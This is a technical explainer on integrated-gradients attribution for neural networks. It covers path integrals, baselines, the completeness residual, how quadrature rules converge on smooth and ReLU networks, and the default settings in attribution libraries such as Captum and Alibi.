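# Convergence and approximation error in integrated gradients

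## What integrated gradients compute and where the approximation enters

Integrated gradients are a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. If a classifier labels a photograph as a fireboat, the method gives every pixel a positive or negative number, and together these numbers account for the classifier's score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which needs only the network's gradients, and ordinary deep-learning software can calculate these. The method is defined by an integral that nobody can solve by hand for a real network, so software approximates it with a finite sum. The approximation is often good, but for some networks and inputs the computed numbers differ substantially from the ones the method defines.

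### Gradients, baselines and paths

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much of a change in the model's output is credited to that feature. The features may be pixels, columns of a table, or the coordinates of an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. The function F maps an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to one output, such as the score for one class. If F is linear, each feature's attribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. The gradient extends this idea to other functions. Its i-th entry, the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

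A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and a network's output tends to flatten once the evidence is plentiful, which is called saturation. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows this by gradually brightening a photograph of a fireboat from black. The predicted probability of "fireboat" rises mostly early, then largely levels off over the last 40% of the brightening, ending at about 0.4. A gradient taken at the finished photograph therefore gives little information about which pixels produced the rise.

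Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable example that shows the problem in its barest form:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f rises with slope 1 from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times value assigns the feature an attribution of 0, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

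Talk of "moving from 0" already assumes a starting point. This is the baseline, the reference input at which the path starts. People who blame an event on a cause usually compare it with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline plays the part of that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, and advised developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. With a baseline x′ in hand, integrated gradients collect the gradient all along the straight line from x′ to x:

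IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the point on the path is 2α. The slope there is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

With two features, the attributions can have opposite signs. *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for the PyTorch attribution library Captum, works through F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros. On the path (3α, α), the output stays at 0 until α = ½. After that, its partial derivatives are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The attributions are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5, and their sum is 1, which equals F(3, 1) − F(0, 0).

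The straight line is only one way from baseline to input. A path method integrates the gradient along any suitable curve γ with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x:

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γ′ᵢ(α) dα

On the straight line, γ′ᵢ(α) is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula reduces to the previous one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines a suitable curve as one that is continuous and piecewise smooth, with partial derivatives that exist at almost every point along it. The points where they don't exist, such as isolated kinks, must have a total length of zero.

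The 2017 paper presented the straight line as the only path that always gives interchangeable features equal credit. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) constructed curved paths that also meet this condition. They saw no reason to prefer those curves in practice, and the straight line remains the usual choice because it is simple.

### Why the exact attributions add up

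In both examples the attributions summed to the change in the output. This property is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the model's output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at that point. Adding up the attributions and moving the sum inside the integral gives

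Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′)

The same argument works for a curved path because the total depends only on the two endpoints, although each feature's share of the total depends on the path.

The fundamental theorem of calculus applies only under certain conditions on F. Sundararajan and colleagues required F to be continuous everywhere and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, and they noted that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet these conditions. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that continuity and a gradient almost everywhere are not quite enough. For example, Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

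Lerma and Lucas's other counterexample is closer to real networks. The function max(x, y) has a gradient almost everywhere in the plane, but its partial derivatives don't exist on the line x = y, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on that line. The same problem arises when two equally bright pixels feed the same max-pooling unit and the baseline is black. They repaired the theorem by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and differentiable at almost every point on the path itself. Common networks satisfy the first requirement, and a path violates the second only if it runs along a kink rather than just crossing one.

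### The m-step sum and the original advice

Up to this point everything is exact. The approximation enters when software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the path, where m is the step count. The 2017 version reads

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This formula spaces the points evenly, ends at the input and weights all gradients equally. Other quadrature rules, which use different points or weights, often approximate the integral more accurately for the same m.

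In the one-variable example, the correct attribution is 1, but the sum can miss part of it. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, where the slope is 0, so the attribution is 0 and the method reduces to gradient times input. With m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25, it is 0.96.

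Completeness makes it possible to measure this shortfall without knowing the exact integral, because F(x) − F(x′) takes only two model evaluations to compute. The difference between the sum of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′) is the completeness residual, which software often calls the convergence delta. Captum can return it alongside the attributions. Dividing its absolute value by the absolute output difference gives the relative residual, here 20% at 5 steps and 4% at 25. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a continuously differentiable F, the absolute residual equals the absolute error in integrating g′. The residual measures only the error in the total, so errors in individual attributions can cancel out.

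Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps were enough in practice to come within 5% of the integral. For a translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. They also recommended that developers check whether the attributions roughly add up to the output difference, and increase the number of steps, m, if they do not.

This was a rule of thumb from a handful of networks, with no count of the inputs that fell outside the 5%. Some later work relied on it rather heavily. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) treated 300 steps as the upper bound for convergence, although the original paper used 1,000 for translation. It compared runs with fewer steps against a 300-step reference and found 128 steps sufficient for the image classifier AlexNet. A survey from July 2026, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,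 still gives 20 to 300 as the typical range, while the TensorFlow tutorial warns that an accurate answer can take thousands of steps.

Step counts in later studies vary widely, falling both above and below the 2017 range, but the advice to check the sum still applies. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on four language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the residual changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and was more variable, and the main experiments used 1,000 steps for it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph networks that model the Earth system, computed attributions with 4 steps and repeated them with 64 as a check.

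### Two meanings of "convergence rate"

Statements about how well integrated gradients converge often use the phrase "convergence rate", and it can mean two unrelated things.

The order of convergence is how fast the error for a given input falls as the number of steps, m, grows, for example in proportion to 1/m or 1/m². *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts the method to features that influence one another, reports that on synthetic data with 100 features the relative residual roughly halved each time m doubled. This is consistent with an error proportional to 1/m.

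The other is the converged share, the fraction of inputs whose error is within a stated tolerance at a stated step count. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) comes close to reporting one. At 64 steps, the overlap between lists of top-ranked items exceeded 0.9 for "the vast majority" of 1,012 validation images, where a converged share would give a percentage.

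The order of convergence and the share of inputs that have converged don't determine each other. Suppose that with m steps, one input has a relative residual of 0.5/m and another has 50/m. Both have the same order of convergence, since each error halves when m doubles. But with a tolerance of 5%, the first input needs 10 steps and the second needs 1,000. At 100 steps, the converged share of this two-input dataset is therefore 50%, which can't be determined from the order of convergence alone.

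Real datasets can be at least this uneven. On biological data with 25,450 samples, pooled over five random seeds, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median absolute residual of 0.0033 for ordinary integrated gradients, with the largest residual about 211,000 times the smallest. Because these residuals are absolute, part of the spread may come from differences in the size of the output change. Even so, a median or a slope on a graph is a poor guide to the worst inputs in such a dataset.

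### Disagreements that more steps leave in place

Two calculations can both converge fully and still give different attributions if they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are exact and complete, but each explains the change from its own baseline.

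Changing the path has a similar effect. Lerma and Lucas use the same product to show that, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), one feature receives the area under the path and the other receives the area above it. These areas are equal on the straight line. On the curve x₂ = x₁² they are ⅓ and ⅔, which again sum to 1. Raising m brings each calculation closer to the exact attributions for its path, but those attributions still differ between the paths.

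*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty about a fictional medical question to the words of the prompt. The prompt includes an eight-token clue, a test result that decides between two plausible answers. This clue received 2.07% of the total attribution magnitude when averaged over 128 baselines made from training prompts, but 52.59% with a single baseline, the same question without the test result. Both calculations had passed numerical checks, which for the 128 baselines took 512 points on most paths and 2,048 on the five that needed refining.

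In the single-baseline run, Achara and colleagues had to realign the shorter prompt to compare the two position by position, and this changed the model's output on it. Without realignment, the prompt with the test result had an uncertainty score 0.479 lower than the prompt without it. Against the realigned baseline, its score was 0.003 higher. The attributions matched this second difference with a residual of only about 0.00001, but that means they explained the 0.003 increase and not the 0.479 decrease that the run was meant to study.

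Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting that carries assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. A black baseline, for instance, makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ equal to 0 for every black pixel, so a blackbird's black feathers receive zero attribution at any step count. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to zero and padding embeddings because models aren't trained to treat them as absence, and instead uses a mask token that the model was trained to treat as "no information".

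When attributions conflict, Sarpong and Commey propose first confirming that both calculations explain the same output at the same granularity, then comparing their baselines and how they define a missing feature, and then measuring the approximation error of each against a run with a larger budget. They count the methods as disagreeing in substance only if these checks don't explain the conflict.

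## How the error shrinks as steps are added

For a given model, input, baseline and path, the remaining error comes from replacing an integral with a sum. The integral has only one variable, the position α on the path, even if the input is a photograph with 150,000 features. The attribution for feature i is xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the area under a curve, which plots the partial derivative of the output with respect to feature i against α. One gradient evaluation gives a value for every feature, so all the curves are sampled at the same m points.

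Multiplying each feature's curve by its xᵢ − x′ᵢ and adding the results gives the slope of the model's output along the path, s(α) = g′(α). The area under s is the output difference F(x) − F(x′). The examples below use s because its exact area is easy to check, but the same rules and bounds apply to each feature's own curve.

### Five quadrature rules

A quadrature rule approximates the area under s by a weighted sum, w₁s(α₁) + … + wₘs(αₘ). Software for integrated gradients commonly offers five:

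- The left rule uses the points 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m, each with weight 1/m.
- The right rule uses 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 with the same weights. This is the 2017 formula.
- The midpoint rule uses the centres of the same m strips, 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on, again with weight 1/m.
- The trapezoid rule uses m evenly spaced points including both 0 and 1. The weights are 1/(m − 1), halved at the two ends, which amounts to joining neighbouring values with straight lines.
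- The Gauss–Legendre rule uses unevenly spaced points, the roots of the m-th Legendre polynomial rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its weights make the sum exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1.

Suppose the output grows along the path as α³. Then s(α) = 3α², and the exact area is 1. In the table, M₂ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of s, and M₂ₘ is the largest absolute value of its 2m-th derivative.

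| Rule | Error for a smooth s | Result, 10 points | Result, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | about −[s(1) − s(0)]/(2m) | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| Right | about +[s(1) − s(0)]/(2m) | 1.155 | 1.076 |
| Midpoint | at most M₂/(24m²) | 0.9975 | 0.9994 |
| Trapezoid | at most M₂/(12(m − 1)²) | 1.0062 | 1.0014 |
| Gauss–Legendre | at most M₂ₘ(m!)⁴/((2m + 1)((2m)!)³) | 1 | 1 |

On a rising curve, the left rule gives each of the m strips the height of its lowest point, so it misses a roughly triangular piece at the top. Each triangle is 1/m wide, and their heights add up to s(1) − s(0), so the missing area is about [s(1) − s(0)]/(2m). The right rule adds triangles of the same size. Both rules are first-order, so doubling m roughly halves the error.

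If s is straight within a strip, the midpoint rule's overshoot on one half cancels its undershoot on the other, so only curvature in s contributes to the error. This makes the rule second-order, so doubling m divides the error by four. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses integrated gradients with 10 steps to estimate how much each internal connection of a language model contributes to its refusals. The method it adapts takes gradients at the right-hand ends of the strips. The paper takes them at the midpoints instead because the error shrinks faster, and the change requires no extra computation.

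Gauss–Legendre has no fixed order for smooth functions, because each added point raises by two the degree of polynomial it integrates exactly. The formula in the table comes from *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023), which uses the rule because of its error rate. At m = 5, the factor multiplying the tenth derivative is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. If s is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, the error falls exponentially as m grows.

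In a network built entirely from polynomials, the error can fall to zero at a known m. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* describes a graph network whose activation is z + θz². Each block with this activation at most doubles the degree of the output, so with four blocks the output has degree at most 16 and the gradient at most 15. Eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate polynomials up to degree 15 exactly, and in the experiments the residual fell to the level of 32-bit rounding at eight points. The residual shrank gradually with the trapezoid rule and with Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas instead of straight lines. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs or to softmax probabilities.

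### Why Gauss–Legendre points crowd towards both ends

Gauss–Legendre points lie approximately where m points spaced evenly around a semicircle would land if dropped straight down onto its diameter. With 50 points, the two nearest the middle of the path are 0.031 apart, and the two nearest each end are 0.0024 apart. About half the points lie in the first or last 15% of the path.

The rule in effect fits a polynomial through the sampled values and takes the area under it. A high-degree polynomial through evenly spaced points tends to swing wildly near the ends of the interval, and placing points more densely there suppresses the swings. *Exactness of quadrature formulas* (Trefethen, 2021) gives the example of 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth bump with an area of about 0.55 between −1 and 1. Integrating the polynomial through 30 evenly spaced points gives −21.8, and using 50 points gives about −25,000.

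That failed rule is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 29, so exactness for polynomials is a poor guide to accuracy on other functions. The evenly spaced rules in the table avoid the problem because they don't fit a high-degree polynomial.

Because Gauss–Legendre points crowd toward the ends of the path, they are about π/2, or 1.57, times as far apart in the middle as m evenly spaced points. They are closer together than even spacing only in roughly the first and last 11% of the path. The rule therefore needs more points to integrate a sharp feature in the middle than one near an end. Trefethen notes that it converges faster for a function with a singularity just past the end of the interval than for one whose singularity is ten times farther away but beside the middle. He still considers it the best choice known for general use, since rules with more evenly spaced points can gain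 at most a factor of about π/2.

### What changes in ReLU networks

The guarantees for the last three rules require s to have at least two derivatives. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers doesn't satisfy this condition. The network is linear between kinks, so its gradient is constant there and jumps to a new value at each kink, which makes s a step function.

For a single ReLU unit that switches on at α = 0.37, with s equal to 0 before that point and 1 after it, the exact area under s is 0.63.

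| Rule | Error, 10 points | Error, 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Right | +0.070 | +0.020 |
| Midpoint | −0.030 | +0.020 |
| Trapezoid | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Gauss–Legendre | +0.018 | +0.021 |

With 20 points, the five errors are about the same size. Doubling the number of points did not change the left rule's error and slightly increased the trapezoid and Gauss–Legendre errors. The error now depends mostly on where the kink falls between two neighbouring points, and that position changes irregularly with m.

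A weaker guarantee survives. The total variation V of s is the sum of all its rises and falls along the path, counted as positive amounts. For a staircase, it is the sum of the sizes of the jumps. Within one strip of width 1/m, s can't differ from its sampled value by more than its variation inside that strip, so the strip's error is at most 1/m times that variation. Adding up the strips gives

|error| ≤ V/m

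for the left and right rules. Midpoints halve the bound, because no part of a strip is more than half a strip from the sampled point. The trapezoid bound is V/(2(m − 1)). For Gauss–Legendre, a single jump of size J in the middle of the path can cause an error of up to about 0.79J/m, compared with 0.5J/m for midpoints. All five errors are therefore bounded by a multiple of 1/m, and choosing a more elaborate rule changes only the multiple.

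In the simplest case, the slope only rises or only falls, so the exact area lies between the left and right sums. These sums differ by |s(1) − s(0)|/m, which here equals V/m. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this argument to bound the error of integrated gradients for a one-layer network with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

Two small examples in Captum's documentation show how much the error depends on where the gradient jumps. The first is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), whose gradient jumps at α = ½. An even number of Gauss–Legendre steps puts half the points on each side of the jump, and the default 50 steps leave a residual of only 0.000012. In the second example, the gradient jumps from 0 to 3 at α = ⅓. With 100 steps, the residual is 0.0057 on an output difference of 2, nearly 500 times the residual in the first example. The bound V/m for the second example is 0.03.

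Some functions fall between a smooth curve and a jump. Xiang and Bornemann (2012), in *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, studied functions such as |x − 0.3|ᵖ, which become less smooth as p shrinks. They found that the Gauss–Legendre error falls as 1/mᵖ⁺¹, which is 1/m²·⁵ for p = 1.5 and 1/m¹·⁵ for p = 0.5. As p approaches 0, the function approaches a constant with a break in it, and the rate approaches 1/m. Their proof covers p ≥ 2, and the evidence for smaller p is numerical.

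*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) reports the same difference between smooth and non-smooth activations in a related problem. Neural operators are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, and the paper rigorously bounds the integrals in their layers. For the smooth activation tanh, the Gauss–Legendre error bound shrinks as 4⁻²ⁿ, where n is the number of points in each cell of the domain, but for ReLU it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of cells.

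The choice of rule still matters for ReLU networks. A path through a large network can cross thousands of kinks, most of them small, so the slope changes in many small steps that approximate a smooth curve. If the slope is high near the baseline and low near the input, as in a classifier that saturates, the left rule overestimates the integral by roughly [s(0) − s(1)]/(2m). The trapezoid rule removes this bias, whether the slope falls smoothly or in small steps.

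Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the approximation error against exact values. They located every kink on the path, multiplied the gradient in each linear piece by the piece's length, and added up the results. For a piecewise-linear network, this sum is the exact integral. On three classifiers for small images, the left rule had a mean relative error of 25–45% at step counts large enough for the attributions to roughly add up to the output difference. The trapezoid rule was significantly more accurate with fewer points. According to *SyReNN* (2021), which describes the software for these exact calculations, this finding led the official implementation of integrated gradients to switch to the trapezoid rule.

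### Random sampling

One can also draw each α at random between 0 and 1, instead of using fixed points, and average the results. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, works this way. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the method draws a baseline and a position on the path together for each sample, and even a single sample gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average.

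If one sample has standard deviation σ, the average of m independent samples has standard deviation σ/√m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. For a fixed baseline, σ² is the average of s² over the path minus the square of the average of s. In the ReLU example, σ² is 0.63 × 0.37, so σ is 0.48 and 20 random points give a typical error of 0.11. The five rules were off by 0.02 to 0.03 with the same number of points.

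Random sampling is therefore a poor choice for a single path, but it is useful when the average also runs over baselines. A regular grid over all possible baseline images is infeasible, whereas the 1/√m rate of random sampling requires no smoothness and doesn't depend on how many features a baseline has. However, a wide spread of baselines increases σ, so more samples are needed.

### A steep transition

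The rates for smooth functions describe what happens once m is large enough, and for some functions that takes many steps. Suppose the model's output along the path is

g(α) = 1/(1 + exp(−200(α − 0.503)))

This curve is smooth and rises from almost exactly 0 to almost exactly 1. Nearly all of the rise is near α = 0.503, and the curve goes from 10% to 90% within only 0.022 of the path. The slope s is a narrow spike with a height of 50, and the exact area under it is 1 to many decimal places.

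| Points | Right rule | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.29 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 2.82 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 20 steps, the right-endpoint rule has points at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and only the one at 0.50 lands on the spike. The slope there is 45.8, and the rule applies that slope across a strip 0.05 wide, which adds 2.29 to the sum. With 25 steps, the nearest points are 0.48 and 0.52, on the low flanks of the spike, and the sum misses two-thirds of the change. Depending on where the transition is centred, 20 steps can return anything from 0.13 to 2.50. The midpoint rule doesn't help here, even though it is second-order. With 20 steps, its nearest points are 0.475 and 0.525, and it returns 0.16.

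The error stays large until the spacing between steps is fine enough to resolve the transition, then falls rapidly. At 50 steps the spacing is 0.02, close to the width of the transition, and the error is 8%. At 100 steps several points fall on the spike and the error is 0.06%, about 130 times smaller. At 200 steps it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The error here falls much faster than first-order. The usual error of the left and right rules is proportional to s(1) − s(0), which vanishes because the slope is practically zero at both ends. The terms in 1/m², 1/m⁴ and so on vanish too, because they depend on the derivatives of s at the ends. The remaining error shrinks exponentially. Trefethen shows the same behaviour for a function that decays towards both ends of an interval, where the error from evenly spaced points falls exponentially to machine precision.

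Gauss–Legendre does worse than the right rule in most rows of the table because the spike sits in the middle of the path, where Gauss–Legendre's points are sparsest. With 50 points it returns 0.58, an error of 42%. Its error formula for smooth functions is no use here, because the tenth derivative of this s contains the factor 200¹¹, about 2 × 10²⁵, which overwhelms the tiny constant in front of it. Gauss–Legendre would do better than the right rule if the spike were near an end of the path, as can happen when a normalisation layer produces a narrow spike close to an all-zero baseline.

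The total-variation bound holds but is much larger than the actual error. The slope rises to 50 and falls back, so its total variation V is 100, and the bound is 5 at 20 steps and 1 at 100 steps. The actual errors are 1.29 and 0.0006. Random sampling is far less accurate than either rule when m is large. The slope has a standard deviation σ of 5.7, so the typical error is 0.57 at 100 samples, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 300,000 samples.

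### Orders measured in practice

A common way to measure the order of convergence is to repeat the calculation with twice as many steps and compare the errors. In the synthetic test from *Causal Integrated Gradients*, the relative residual roughly halved with each doubling, as expected of a first-order method.

The halving of the error in this experiment doesn't show how ordinary integrated gradients converge on a nonlinear network. The causal version of the method has two sources of numerical error: the right-endpoint sum and the derivative along the path, which it estimates from the difference between successive points. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/m, and the experiment didn't separate them. Ordinary integrated gradients don't have the second error, because they use the exact derivative. The model was also linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and any sensible integration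 rule is exact for ordinary integrated gradients. Their relative residual at 100 steps was about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.2% for the causal version.

Swain and Singhi (2024) provide better evidence on that in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. They ran ordinary integrated gradients on about 40,000 photographs that the classifier InceptionV3 had labelled correctly. The relative residual was 0.708 with 16 points, 0.374 with 32, 0.166 with 64 and 0.066 with 128. Successive doublings therefore divided it by 1.9, 2.3 and 2.5. This is somewhat faster than first-order convergence but well short of the factor of 4 that a second-order rule would give. Even at 128 points, the residual is above the 5% target that Sundararajan and colleagues set.

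Swain and Singhi also derived an error estimate for the left rule, ½ Σ |s′(αᵢ)|(αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)², which is approximately V/(2m) for evenly spaced points, and used it to space the points unevenly. On InceptionV3, the gradient changed fastest around α = 0.1, where the model first recognises a photograph brightening from black. Gauss–Legendre points are about as dense there as evenly spaced ones, so their crowding towards the endpoints helps little where this model's integral is hardest to approximate.

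### Default rules in software

The explanation libraries Captum, Alibi and Xplique all use 50 steps, either by default or in their standard example. Captum defaults to Gauss–Legendre and offers four other rules. Alibi offers the same five, and the standard example in its documentation also uses Gauss–Legendre. Xplique uses the trapezoid rule, which is more accurate than the left rule according to its documentation.

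The claim in Captum's documentation that Gauss–Legendre "approximates the fastest" is true for smooth functions that the sample points already resolve, but isn't guaranteed for ReLU networks. For the steep transition above, Captum's default settings would return 0.58, while the right Riemann rule returns 1.08.

Changing the rule doesn't add computing time. With any rule, Captum's source code creates the m interpolated inputs, takes a gradient at each, multiplies the gradients by the rule's weights and adds them up, so only the positions and weights differ. Every input gets the same positions for a given rule and step count. The code doesn't add steps when the residual is large, and it returns the residual only if the user asks for it.

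A library's version of a rule can differ from the standard one. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, which a comment says is copied from Captum's module, places the trapezoid rule's m points 1/(m − 1) apart but bases their weights on 1/m, so the weights add up to 1 − 1/m instead of 1. At 50 steps, this makes every trapezoid result 2% too low, even for a linear model, where the rule should be exact. In the α³ example, a correct trapezoid rule with 50 points is off by 0.02%, while this version is off by 2%. The shortfall shrinks only as 1/m, so the second-order rule becomes first-order.

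## Measuring the error on a single input

The error bounds for quadrature rules depend on quantities such as the total variation of the slope, which nobody knows in advance for a real network, so users must estimate the error from the computed attributions. The completeness residual and its relative form need only the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. The other common checks compare the attributions with a second calculation, usually a reference run with many more steps.

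In the table, Â is the list of computed attributions, R is the list of attributions from the reference run, and ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of a list v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Check | Calculation | Use of the attributions that it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness residual, δ | Sum of Â minus the output difference | Splitting an output change into parts that must add up |
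| Relative residual | Size of δ ÷ size of the output difference | Judging that split against a percentage tolerance |
| Relative distance | ‖Â − R‖ ÷ ‖R‖ | Quoting or averaging the values of individual features |
| Cosine similarity | Â·R ÷ (‖Â‖ ‖R‖) | Drawing heatmaps, which show only relative sizes |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between the two orderings | Masking features in order of importance |
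| Top-k overlap | Features shared by the two top-k lists ÷ k | Naming the few most important features |

### The completeness residual

δ is positive when the attributions sum to more than the output difference and negative when they sum to less. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* uses this convention. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on banks' stress tests and credit-loss forecasts, instead subtracts the attributions from the output difference, which reverses the sign. Anyone comparing signed residuals across tools has to check which convention each tool uses.

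If δ is consistently positive across inputs, the rule probably has a systematic bias, as the left rule does on a classifier that saturates. The absolute value of δ is safer to average over several calculations, because residuals of opposite sign cancel. Achara and colleagues therefore checked each baseline's residual separately before averaging the attributions over 128 baselines.

According to Captum's documentation, the residual "may serve as a proxy of correctness" of the approximation. This works only if the gradients and the output difference come from the same function. In Seldon's code, they don't when a binary classifier has a single output and the user specifies which class to explain. For class 1, the code reverses the sign of the outputs but not the gradients, and for class 0 it reverses the gradients but not the outputs. Perfectly accurate attributions then have a residual of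 twice the output difference, regardless of the number of steps.

Rounding sets a lower limit on the residual. Near 100, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so the residual for a score of that size can't be measured much more finely than that. The 16-bit formats common in language models are far coarser. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0005 apart in FP16 and 0.004 apart in BF16, so a tolerance of 0.001 on a probability makes little sense in BF16. Achara and colleagues ran their main attributions in 16-bit arithmetic and switched to 32-bit for the strictest numerical checks.

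### Why the residual equals an integration error

The residual equals the quadrature rule's error in integrating s(α), the slope of the model's output along the path.

Take any rule with points αₖ and weights wₖ, and write γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) for the straight path. The computed attribution of feature i is

Âᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) Σₖ wₖ ∂F(γ(αₖ))/∂xᵢ

Adding up the features and exchanging the order of the two finite sums gives

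Σᵢ Âᵢ = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F(γ(αₖ))/∂xᵢ = Σₖ wₖ s(αₖ)

The last step is the chain rule, which turns the inner sum into the slope at αₖ. By completeness, the output difference F(x) − F(x′) is the integral of s. Subtracting it leaves

δ = Σₖ wₖ s(αₖ) − ∫₀¹ s(α) dα

The right-hand side is the rule's estimate of the area under s minus the true area. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* gives this proof for the right rule and a continuously differentiable F. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of points or weights, so it also covers the other rules. It extends to ReLU networks as long as completeness holds and no sample point falls on a kink.

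The same identity shows what the residual leaves open. Let eᵢ = Âᵢ − Aᵢ be the error in feature i, where Aᵢ is the exact attribution. The exact attributions add up to the output difference, so

δ = Σᵢ eᵢ, and therefore |δ| ≤ Σᵢ |eᵢ|

A large residual δ proves that the attributions are wrong. With n features, the absolute errors in the attributions add up to at least |δ|, so at least one attribution is off by |δ|/n or more. The attributions can also be wrong when the residual is small, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

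### How errors in individual features cancel

The steep sigmoid from the previous section, here written h(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−200(z − 0.503))), gives a simple case. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. With 20 steps, the right rule returns 2.29 and −2.29. The errors are +1.29 and −1.29, and the residual is 0. More steps can't reveal the problem through the residual, because the two slopes cancel at every point on the path. The curve s is 0 everywhere, and every rule integrates it perfectly.

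The output difference is also 0 here, so the relative residual is undefined. We can avoid this by adding a third feature. The function h(x₁) − h(x₂) + x₃/2 has an output difference of 0.5 between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and its exact attributions are 1, −1 and 0.5. The table shows the right rule's results, and its last three columns compare them with the exact attributions, ranked from most positive to most negative.

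| Steps | Computed attributions | Relative residual | Relative distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.29, −2.29, 0.50 | 0% | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.33, −0.33, 0.50 | 0% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.08, −1.08, 0.50 | 0% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00, −1.00, 0.50 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

At 20 steps, two of the three values are more than double what they should be, but the features are in the right order. At 25 steps the order is also wrong, because the third feature ranks above the first. The relative residual is 0% in every row.

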